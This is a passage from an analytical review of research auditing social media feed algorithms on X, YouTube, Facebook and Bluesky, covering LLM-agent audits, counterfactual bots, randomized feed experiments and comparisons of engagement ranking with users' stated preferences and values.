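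About three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the test accounts in one 2021 audit followed fewer than 60. When a user follows few accounts, there are fewer fresh posts to choose from, so the chronological and ranked feeds have less room to differ. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the typical tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit with small follow lists would therefore measure a gap of two hours, when the gap for ordinary users is nearly four. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures show that the difference in the variety of sources also grows as users follow more people, although they write at one point that such audits may overstate this difference.

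Short sessions exaggerate how much ranking reduces the variety of authors in a feed. An auditor who records only the top ten tweets would find 40% less variety in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. With realistic session lengths, which have a median of 30 tweets, the difference is 30%.

The simulated ranker was not designed to favor any political side and used only predicted likes and reposts. Yet across all users, it showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than the chronological feed did. The results differed by users' own politics, with far-left users seeing 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist party. The ranker mostly showed users tweets from politicians they agreed with, although far-left users also saw more from some far-right politicians who shared their hostility to elites.

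The way an auditor counts exposure can change whether a ranked feed appears to increase or decrease it. Among far-left users, 9.7% fewer people saw at least one tweet from the left-wing party La France Insoumise in the ranked feed, but the party's tweets appeared 34.4% more often. Twitter's own 2021 experiment counted the people who saw tweets, so it could have missed such increases.

Real feeds are more complicated than this simulation, which includes only posts from followed accounts and doesn't learn from what users do. It can't show why Twitter amplified the right, only that a ranker with no political preference can produce a similar tilt.

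### AI agents on X

Scripted accounts differ obviously from people because they watch everything or always accept the next video. Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model in their audit of X. They ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on US election day. GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which the team built from US census data and a Pew Research Center typology that divides Americans into nine political groups.

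Before the experiment, each agent chose accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. Each was then scheduled for eight sessions of about ten minutes a day, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The agent could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

The team compared how common each kind of post was in the two feeds:

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
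| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically significant.

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but they were rare, so the increase was about 15 posts per thousand. Political posts increased by about 54 per thousand.

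Amplification compares each group's For You feed with its own Following feed, so the row on toxic posts does not show that left-leaning personas had more toxic feeds than right-leaning ones. For example, if 3.0% of posts were toxic in the Following feeds of left-leaning personas and 5.6% in those of right-leaning ones, the changes in the table would bring both groups' For You feeds to about 5.4%.

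The rows on right- and left-leaning posts are harder to explain by users' tastes. In the French simulation, ranking by engagement mostly favoured each user's own side. On X, right-leaning posts increased about equally for both groups, while left-leaning posts did not increase even for left-leaning personas. Morosini and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tilt in what X shows. But the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the audit ran during and just after Donald Trump's victory, when popular posts may have leaned right for reasons unrelated to ranking. X also influenced the baseline, since the agents chose whom to follow from its suggestions.

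The second part of the audit measured Δ_π(s₁, s₀), the average change in a feed when X receives signal s₁ instead of s₀ and the account's behavior, π, stays the same. Here π was the persona's prompt, the written instructions that all 80 of its accounts shared. The researchers changed only the information available to X, such as an account's birth date.

The 80 accounts formed four groups of 20. One group was the control, and the other three differed from it in apparent age, gender or location. No average effect was significant after correction for multiple tests, though X probably responded to some signals for some personas. The responses varied most for left-leaning posts, where seven effects within single personas were significant before correction and their direction differed between personas.

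The null result for gender could mean either that X ignores gender or that it didn't infer gender from the display names. X doesn't ask users for their gender, so the team signalled it through the display name and assumed that X would infer it.

### Do AI agents behave like people?

AI agents fix one fault of scripted accounts, because they can respond differently to a joke, a news report and an insult, but they don't necessarily respond as a person would. Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o has no lived experience and may bring biases to its role. For instance, it may play a conservative who is more consistently conservative than most real ones. They also set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the agents lacked much of the inconsistency of real people.

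The agents were also unusually active, because their prompt required them to engage with at least one post in every five to give X enough to learn from. The volunteers whose data Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used liked or reposted about one tweet in 150. The comparison isn't exact, because following an author and reading replies also counted as engagement for the agents, but the gap is very large.

However, the agents saw few posts. The audit recorded just over 200,000 views, or roughly 180 per account in 24 days. The median volunteer in the French data would see that many tweets in about six sessions. So X was responding to accounts that were new, rarely present and very quick to react. The time they spent on a post also did not reflect interest, because it depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer. That would be a more serious problem on TikTok, which relies heavily on viewing time.

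How much this matters depends on the result. Morosini and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need lifelike agents, only agents that behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. This is a good defence of the tests of age, gender and location. If GPT-4o likes too many posts about sport, it does so in both groups, so the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's result from the other's. But the error may not cancel out if the bias depends on what X shows. Suppose X shows slightly more insults to accounts that look older, and GPT-4o reacts to insults far more than people do. X may then show those accounts many more insults, which would make the measured effect too large.

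The defence doesn't apply to the table above. The agents' reactions influenced what X recommended, so different agents might have produced different levels of amplification, as the researchers acknowledge. The 80.3% figure is for new accounts on which GPT-4o simulated left-leaning Americans, and the increase for real left-leaning users could have been much larger or smaller.

Auditors could test how realistic their agents are by showing them the posts that real volunteers saw and comparing the reactions. They could also run the same audit with several language models and see whether the results agree. Until someone runs these checks, the strongest reason to use AI agents is experimental control. An auditor who repeats the study with a newer model loses that control, because π changes with the model.

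### Rules, ethics and load

Platforms generally forbid fake accounts, so auditors take steps to hide theirs. The team that audited X added human-like pauses, varied the login times and gave each account an IP address in the right location. It also worked with a law clinic and cites Sandvig v. Barr, a US case brought by researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination. The court concluded that breaking a site's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. A platform can still delete the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

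University ethics boards have raised few objections. The board at UC Davis exempted the YouTube audit because it involved no human subjects, and the X team also obtained an exemption. The X team's agents never posted, which limited their effect on other users, but they liked real posts and followed real people.

Large audits can inflate a platform's view counts. The 100,000 YouTube browsers watched 9.9 million training videos, for up to about 83,000 hours in total. Only 23,735 of these videos were different, so each was watched about 420 times on average. Chandio and colleagues cite evidence that YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds or less, so the audit may have added hundreds of false views to each video. Smaller audits avoid most of this inflation, but they are easier to stop. The Abu Dhabi team had planned to collect TikTok data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025,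 but the collection ended when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024.

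## Telling the algorithm's effect from the user's choice

If a man's YouTube history is full of far-right videos, the recommender may have led him to them, or he may have gone looking for them and would have found them on any site. His history would look the same either way. Auditors can use test accounts to see what a recommender offers, but because these accounts have no preferences, they can't show what a person would have watched without it. Even if the recommender led him to the videos, they may not have changed his views.

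Whether the algorithm changed what someone saw is a separate causal question from whether seeing it changed that person, and researchers need different study designs to answer the two.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied what people see. They picked 125 YouTube viewing histories from the recorded desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 came from viewers of far-right news, including all the heaviest such viewers in the sample.

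For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The control account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three, the counterfactual bots, instead followed fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar suggestion, and one took a random video from the homepage.

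The researchers scored each video by its channel's politics, with 0 as neutral and positive scores on the right, and subtracted:

preference = y_person − y_rule

Here y_person is the partisanship of the videos the control account watched, and y_rule is the same measure for a rule-following account. If the person's last 60 videos average +0.16 and the sidebar account's average +0.06, the gap is +0.10, and the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. A negative gap would mean YouTube was pushing the person further right.

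The gap was small for centrists. It was positive for far-right viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in their histories. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The researchers conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

They also tested how quickly recommendations change after a person's tastes change. Accounts with far-right histories switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

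"Preference" is too strong a word for this gap, because the people in the data used YouTube with its recommender running. If someone discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2020 and now goes back to it unprompted, the method counts those visits as preference. The experiment shows what would happen if he let YouTube make all his choices from now on, but not what he would be watching if YouTube had never recommended anything. The findings also apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

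Another way to remove choice is to have real people follow a rule. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), participants logged in to their own YouTube accounts and kept clicking the recommendation in an assigned position. Liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations, but few people reached extreme content.

Recommendations evidently do influence what people watch, even if on average they steer far-right viewers towards the middle. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent users. For some of them, a browser extension secretly played videos from reliable news channels in a background tab, which gave YouTube evidence of an interest in news that the user may not have had. YouTube then recommended more news, and these people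 watched more of it. Recommendations affected later viewing more strongly than viewing affected later recommendations. A banner that reminded users of the benefits of news had no effect.

### Recording and altering real feeds

Auditors can also study real users' feeds. But a record of watched videos, whether from a browsing panel or a user's donated data download, usually leaves out the recommendations the person passed over. From that record alone, an auditor can't tell whether the person has narrow tastes or the algorithm offered a narrow range of videos.

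A browser extension can fill this gap by saving what appears on the page. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used one that captured the first 100 posts from each of a participant's two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. It saved them to a file on the participant's computer, and the participant then uploaded the file. Even with extra pay, only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension. Such extensions also miss what people see on their phones.

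An extension can alter a feed as well as record it. It intercepts posts before they reach the screen and sends them to a server, which returns them in a different order. This lets researchers run a randomised experiment without the platform's permission. They can also randomly assign people to feeds the platform already offers, which was Gauthier and colleagues' main method.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

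In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Before the study, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

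The design amounts to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed with those assigned to stay on the chronological one. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, they compared those assigned to switch to the chronological feed with those assigned to stay. They analysed people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, and about 85% said they had mostly or always used it.

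| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9* |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8* |
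| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2* |

*Not statistically significant.

The researchers also combined all questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

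Party loyalty and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own) did not change in either experiment. The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

Differences between the captured feeds may explain the conservative shift. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The algorithmic feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so an auditor who looked only at that balance would not have predicted the shift.

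Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did not undo its effect because the algorithm introduces people to new accounts, which they follow and then keep seeing in the chronological feed. People who had switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. The researchers estimated that posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

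If this is right, the problem with chronological baselines that Lum and Lazovich found in their simulation also affects real users.

But the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted. The 9-point estimate has a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it and were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control.

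No user in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. A press summary from Nature, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence when it presents the effects as shown to persist after users return to the chronological feed. Persistence is a plausible inference from results in two different groups of people. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some users, switch it off again, and survey them a few months later.

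X has also replaced its ranker since 2023, so the size and even the direction of the effect could be different now.

### Meta's election study

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't change political attitudes comes from a collaboration between Meta and academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

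This fits with the X experiment, because the Meta study tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Its participants had already been using algorithmic feeds. If those feeds had influenced whom they followed and what they believed, three months without the algorithm might not have reversed it.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, which the study did not mention. These measures, which Meta called "break glass", aimed to slow viral content and tighten moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Using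 a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

A rough calculation suggests that this criticism reduces the algorithm's effect by about half at most, and does not reverse it. For every 100 views untrustworthy sources had in the chronological feed, they had 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, so the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The true figure may be closer to the original 41%, since the measures covered only part of the study. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy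 sources differently, and election misinformation may have surged at the same time.

Science published the criticism alongside an editorial and a letter from the original authors, as Courthouse News reported. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The random assignment also remains valid for the feeds that people had at the time. However, the critics have a strong case that readers needed to know the control feed had changed. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* later extended the complaint to other studies from the collaboration and to their reliance on Meta's own classifiers.

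The dispute has less bearing on the finding about attitudes. The emergency measures widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, which should have made an effect easier to detect if such content changes attitudes quickly.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content and left the rest of the feed largely unchanged. They studied 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024.

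A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts that matched the user's politics to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ordering.

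The researchers measured people's feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In short surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four. Those differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

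The effects on warmth are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. They are also similar in size, although one treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by 23%. The experiment shows that the amount of hostile content in a feed affects feelings over about a week. It doesn't measure the overall effect of X's algorithm on people, since the control groups had that algorithm too.

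A longer experiment found a similar but smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 people. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Two rankings had significant effects by themselves. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from credible outlets.

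Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on what it measures in people. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in an engagement-ranked feed than in a chronological one before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more common after it. People with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, so a study that measured only behaviour would have found no significant effect.

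### When a null result is informative

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four recommendations. Some people got sets in which three of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal number from each side. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme.

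The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. This is useful evidence against the idea that a few partisan recommendations can radicalise an ordinary viewer. But people watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the result can't rule out an effect from years of watching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a small, susceptible group could still be affected.

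The size of the treatment matters as much as its length. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a newer paper from the 2020 Meta collaboration. In that study, researchers removed posts by known untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months and found no change in beliefs or polarisation. But on Facebook this meant removing only about three of the 250 posts that a user saw each day. The study is good evidence that removing a few such posts has little effect on most people, but much weaker evidence about the most exposed 2.5% of users, who got about 60% of their political and social content from such sources' pages and groups. The researchers found no effect on heavy consumers either, but those estimates are less precise.

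A study also has to be large enough to detect the effect. If the true effect is 0.027 standard deviations, as Stray and colleagues estimated, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for answers to an earlier survey would reduce that to about 4,300 per group if those answers explain 80% of the variation in the later ones. A trial with 500 per group would almost certainly miss an effect this small, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be weak evidence that there is none.

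By this standard, the null result from switching X's algorithm off is quite informative. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations. That excludes a liberal shift of 0.12, the size needed to cancel the effect of switching the algorithm on, so seven weeks without the algorithm did not produce such a shift among people who had been using it. But the result is compatible both with a lasting effect and with no effect on these people at all, which means a platform can't use it as proof that its algorithm is harmless.

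### Effects on everyone at once

All these trials compare individuals who use the same platform at the same time. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such trials suit outcomes that are separate for each person, but not collective outcomes that depend on how people interact, such as the polarisation of a whole society.

Suppose that 10% of political posts on a platform are hostile. A new ranker rewards hostility, and over several years politicians and newspapers respond until 15% of their posts are hostile. The ranker also favours these posts, so they take up 18% of the algorithmic feed. If researchers then move half of their participants to a chronological feed, 15% of the posts those people see will be hostile. The trial would measure an effect of 3 percentage points, although the ranker has raised exposure by 8. The other 5 points come from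 the change in what people post, which affects both groups equally, so adding participants would not reveal them.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform applied them to everyone, because creators would have a reason to post more constructively and users would share less divisive content as they became less polarised. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it in their experiment. Creators could also learn to write posts that score well without being any more constructive.

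To measure collective effects, researchers would have to compare whole communities, for instance by having a platform change its ranking in some regions months before others. That requires the platform's cooperation, and with only a few dozen regions, a modest effect would be hard to tell from ordinary differences between them.

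## Engagement compared with what users say they want

Platforms often defend their rankings by saying that users get what they want. Auditors can test this by asking users to judge their own feeds. If users say they don't want many of the posts they get, that is evidence against the defence, whatever anyone else thinks of those posts.

People express their wishes in several ways, which can conflict. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour. A ranker that predicts engagement relies on them, because it treats a reply to a post as a sign that the user wants more posts like it. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, since people don't always do what they say and may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

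Values are broader than engagement or stated preferences. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines them as beliefs about desirable end states. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that values apply across situations, while attitudes and norms tend to depend on context. For example, someone can value caring for others, ask for fewer political posts, and still spend the evening arguing about politics.

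Revealed preferences also depend on which behaviour the observer records. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan report in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* that people pay attention to a wider range of material than they like or share. A ranker trained on likes will therefore infer narrower tastes than one trained on what people read.

### Twitter users rate their tweets

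*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports the most direct test of whether a feed matches its users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues showed each of 806 participants the top ten tweets from that person's algorithmic and chronological feeds, in random order. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, and answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel.

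| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other political side | −0.17 |
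| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. That gap was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the algorithmic feed about 55 times in 100. Some of the gap may come from tweets by strangers, which only the algorithmic feed contained.

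Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. But users said they preferred the political tweets in a different feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and took the ten highest-scoring of about 20 tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and fewer of its tweets expressed hostility to a political side.

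But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in the stated-preference feed as in Twitter's, and users' feelings towards the two sides didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

This drawback may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Many tweets also had tied scores, and the researchers broke the ties at random. If a user wanted more tweets like 14 of the 20, the feed showed a random ten of those 14. When the researchers instead favored less hostile tweets in breaking ties, the feed contained much less hostile content without showing users more from their own side. But this version no longer follows only users'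 wishes, because the researchers decided that less hostility was better.

### What X amplified in 2024

A person can want to see a post that conflicts with their values, so comparing a feed with users' values is a different test from comparing it with what they say they want to see. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's priorities among 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and estimated how each value affected a post's chance of appearing in the For You feed.

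Readers can disagree about which values a post expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues address this problem in *Whose Values?*, and the labelling method accounts for these disagreements.

The team compared users' values with the posts using Spearman's rank correlation. This is +1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with how common each value was among posts from the accounts they followed. With the values that X amplified, the correlation was −0.150. The researchers then broke the results down by party:

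| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

X was most likely to amplify posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and what X amplified was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The difference between the parties is therefore fairly well supported, but it isn't clear that X's ranking worked against Republicans' values at all. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team say the amplified content was more than four times more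 misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio isn't very meaningful because the Republican figure is close to zero and changes sign between studies.

A negative correlation with amplification doesn't mean the feed as a whole conflicts with a user's values. Suppose 20% of the posts from accounts a user follows express caring and 5% express tradition, and X changes these shares to 18% and 6%. X has demoted caring and amplified tradition, but caring is still three times as common. The correlation also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

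The researchers appear to have estimated one set of amplification effects for all users, not a separate set for each person. If so, X could have produced the result by giving everyone a little more content expressing tradition and a little less expressing caring, if most participants ranked caring above tradition. The result therefore may not show that X worked out what each user dislikes and served more of it. The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation, −0.169 to −0.132, would also be too narrow, because it would reflect differences among users but not errors in the shared estimates.

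### Do angry replies explain it?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that because X weights replies heavily, it shows them more such posts, which draw more replies. They note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions. If all the other reactions were likes, though, replies would still supply about two-thirds of the weighted total under the 2023 weights and about two-fifths under the August 2026 weights.

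The evidence about what people reply to is much weaker. The team recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies, split between the parties. Republicans' replies were, if anything, slightly in line with their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the evidence by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested the proposed feedback loop.

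Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly supported the explanation but disputed that it still applied. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. A month earlier, X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

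Bier gave no data for this figure, and X itself had not formally responded, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The code that X published five days before Bier's post adds 15 to the reply weight for mutual followers instead of multiplying it by 15, so Bier may have been describing the change loosely. The code also leaves the weight on angry replies to strangers unchanged, and would reduce ragebait only by moving friends' posts above it. The 2024 measurements describe an earlier feed, so someone would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the new one is better.

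### Or are replies a sign of thought?

Li and Gao treat replies as a good sign. They borrow psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, and classify likes and reposts as fast reactions and replies and quotes as slow ones. Because X's score is a sum, likes can make up for missing replies. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it helps low-credibility posts, which rely more on one-click reactions.

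Of the 2,083 combinations of weights that Li and Gao tried, about three-quarters gave low-credibility posts more exposure relative to high-credibility ones. The rule they propose instead, which they call a gate, multiplies the ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1:

S_gated = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

Here S is the ordinary score and S_slow is the part that comes from replies and quotes. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when S_slow reaches the threshold θ, and c sets how steeply it rises.

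Suppose two posts both score 1.2, with replies and quotes contributing 0.9 to the first score and 0.3 to the second. If θ is 1 and c is 0.5, the gate multiplies the first score by 0.45 and the second by 0.20, giving 0.54 and 0.24. The post that people are more likely to answer now ranks well ahead.

In the simulation, a threshold of 1 cut low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by 5.0%, and a threshold of 2 cut it by 8.1%. These are relative reductions, so at the higher threshold a share of 20% would fall to about 18.4%. The top tenth of posts stayed the same, because most of the reordering happened in the middle of the ranking.

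Li and Gao misleadingly describe this as narrowing the gap between low- and high-credibility posts. In their simulation, low-credibility posts already got only 37% as much exposure on average as high-credibility ones under the ordinary formula, and the gate, which requires replies, puts them further behind. The simulation therefore doesn't show that X's formula favours misinformation overall. One-click reactions also contribute less to the score than the theory might suggest. Among posts with similar total engagement, predicted replies alone supplied about four-fifths of the average low-credibility post's score.

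The gate also failed to pick out misleading claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, which are corrections written by X users. In almost all of these notes, users called the post misleading. These posts got a smaller share of their engagement from one-click reactions than similar posts without notes. One possible explanation is that people reply to misleading posts to object, as Epstein and colleagues' account suggests, but posts that start arguments may also be more likely to get a note.

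### What would decide between them

The two accounts can both be partly right because they measure different things. A careful reply can be angry, and a post from a reliable source can clash with a reader's values. Hostility can also spread through one-click reactions, not just replies. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents.

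The accounts conflict over what a reply indicates about a post. Researchers could start by reading a large sample of replies and recording whether each one agrees with the post, insults its author or gives a reason. If replies to low-credibility posts are mostly insults, it is a mistake to treat replies as a sign of quality. Researchers could also ask people, soon after they reply, whether they want more posts like the one they answered. A ranker should treat a thoughtful objection differently depending on whether its author enjoyed the argument or would rather have avoided it.

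Researchers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns users to the ordinary score, a score with a much lower reply weight, or Li and Gao's gate. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the lower weight should bring the feed closer to Democrats' values, and the gate could move it further away. If Li and Gao are right, the gate, but not the lower weight, should reduce exposure to low-credibility posts. Both could be right, and a platform would then have to choose between a feed with more credible sources and one that fits its users' values better.

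X's own changes provide a weaker test. Since the 2024 audit, X has published a lower weight for replies and a bonus for friends' posts. If replies caused the misalignment for Democrats, a repeat audit should now find less of it. But X has also replaced its prediction model, which could explain any improvement instead.

### Can users judge their own feeds?

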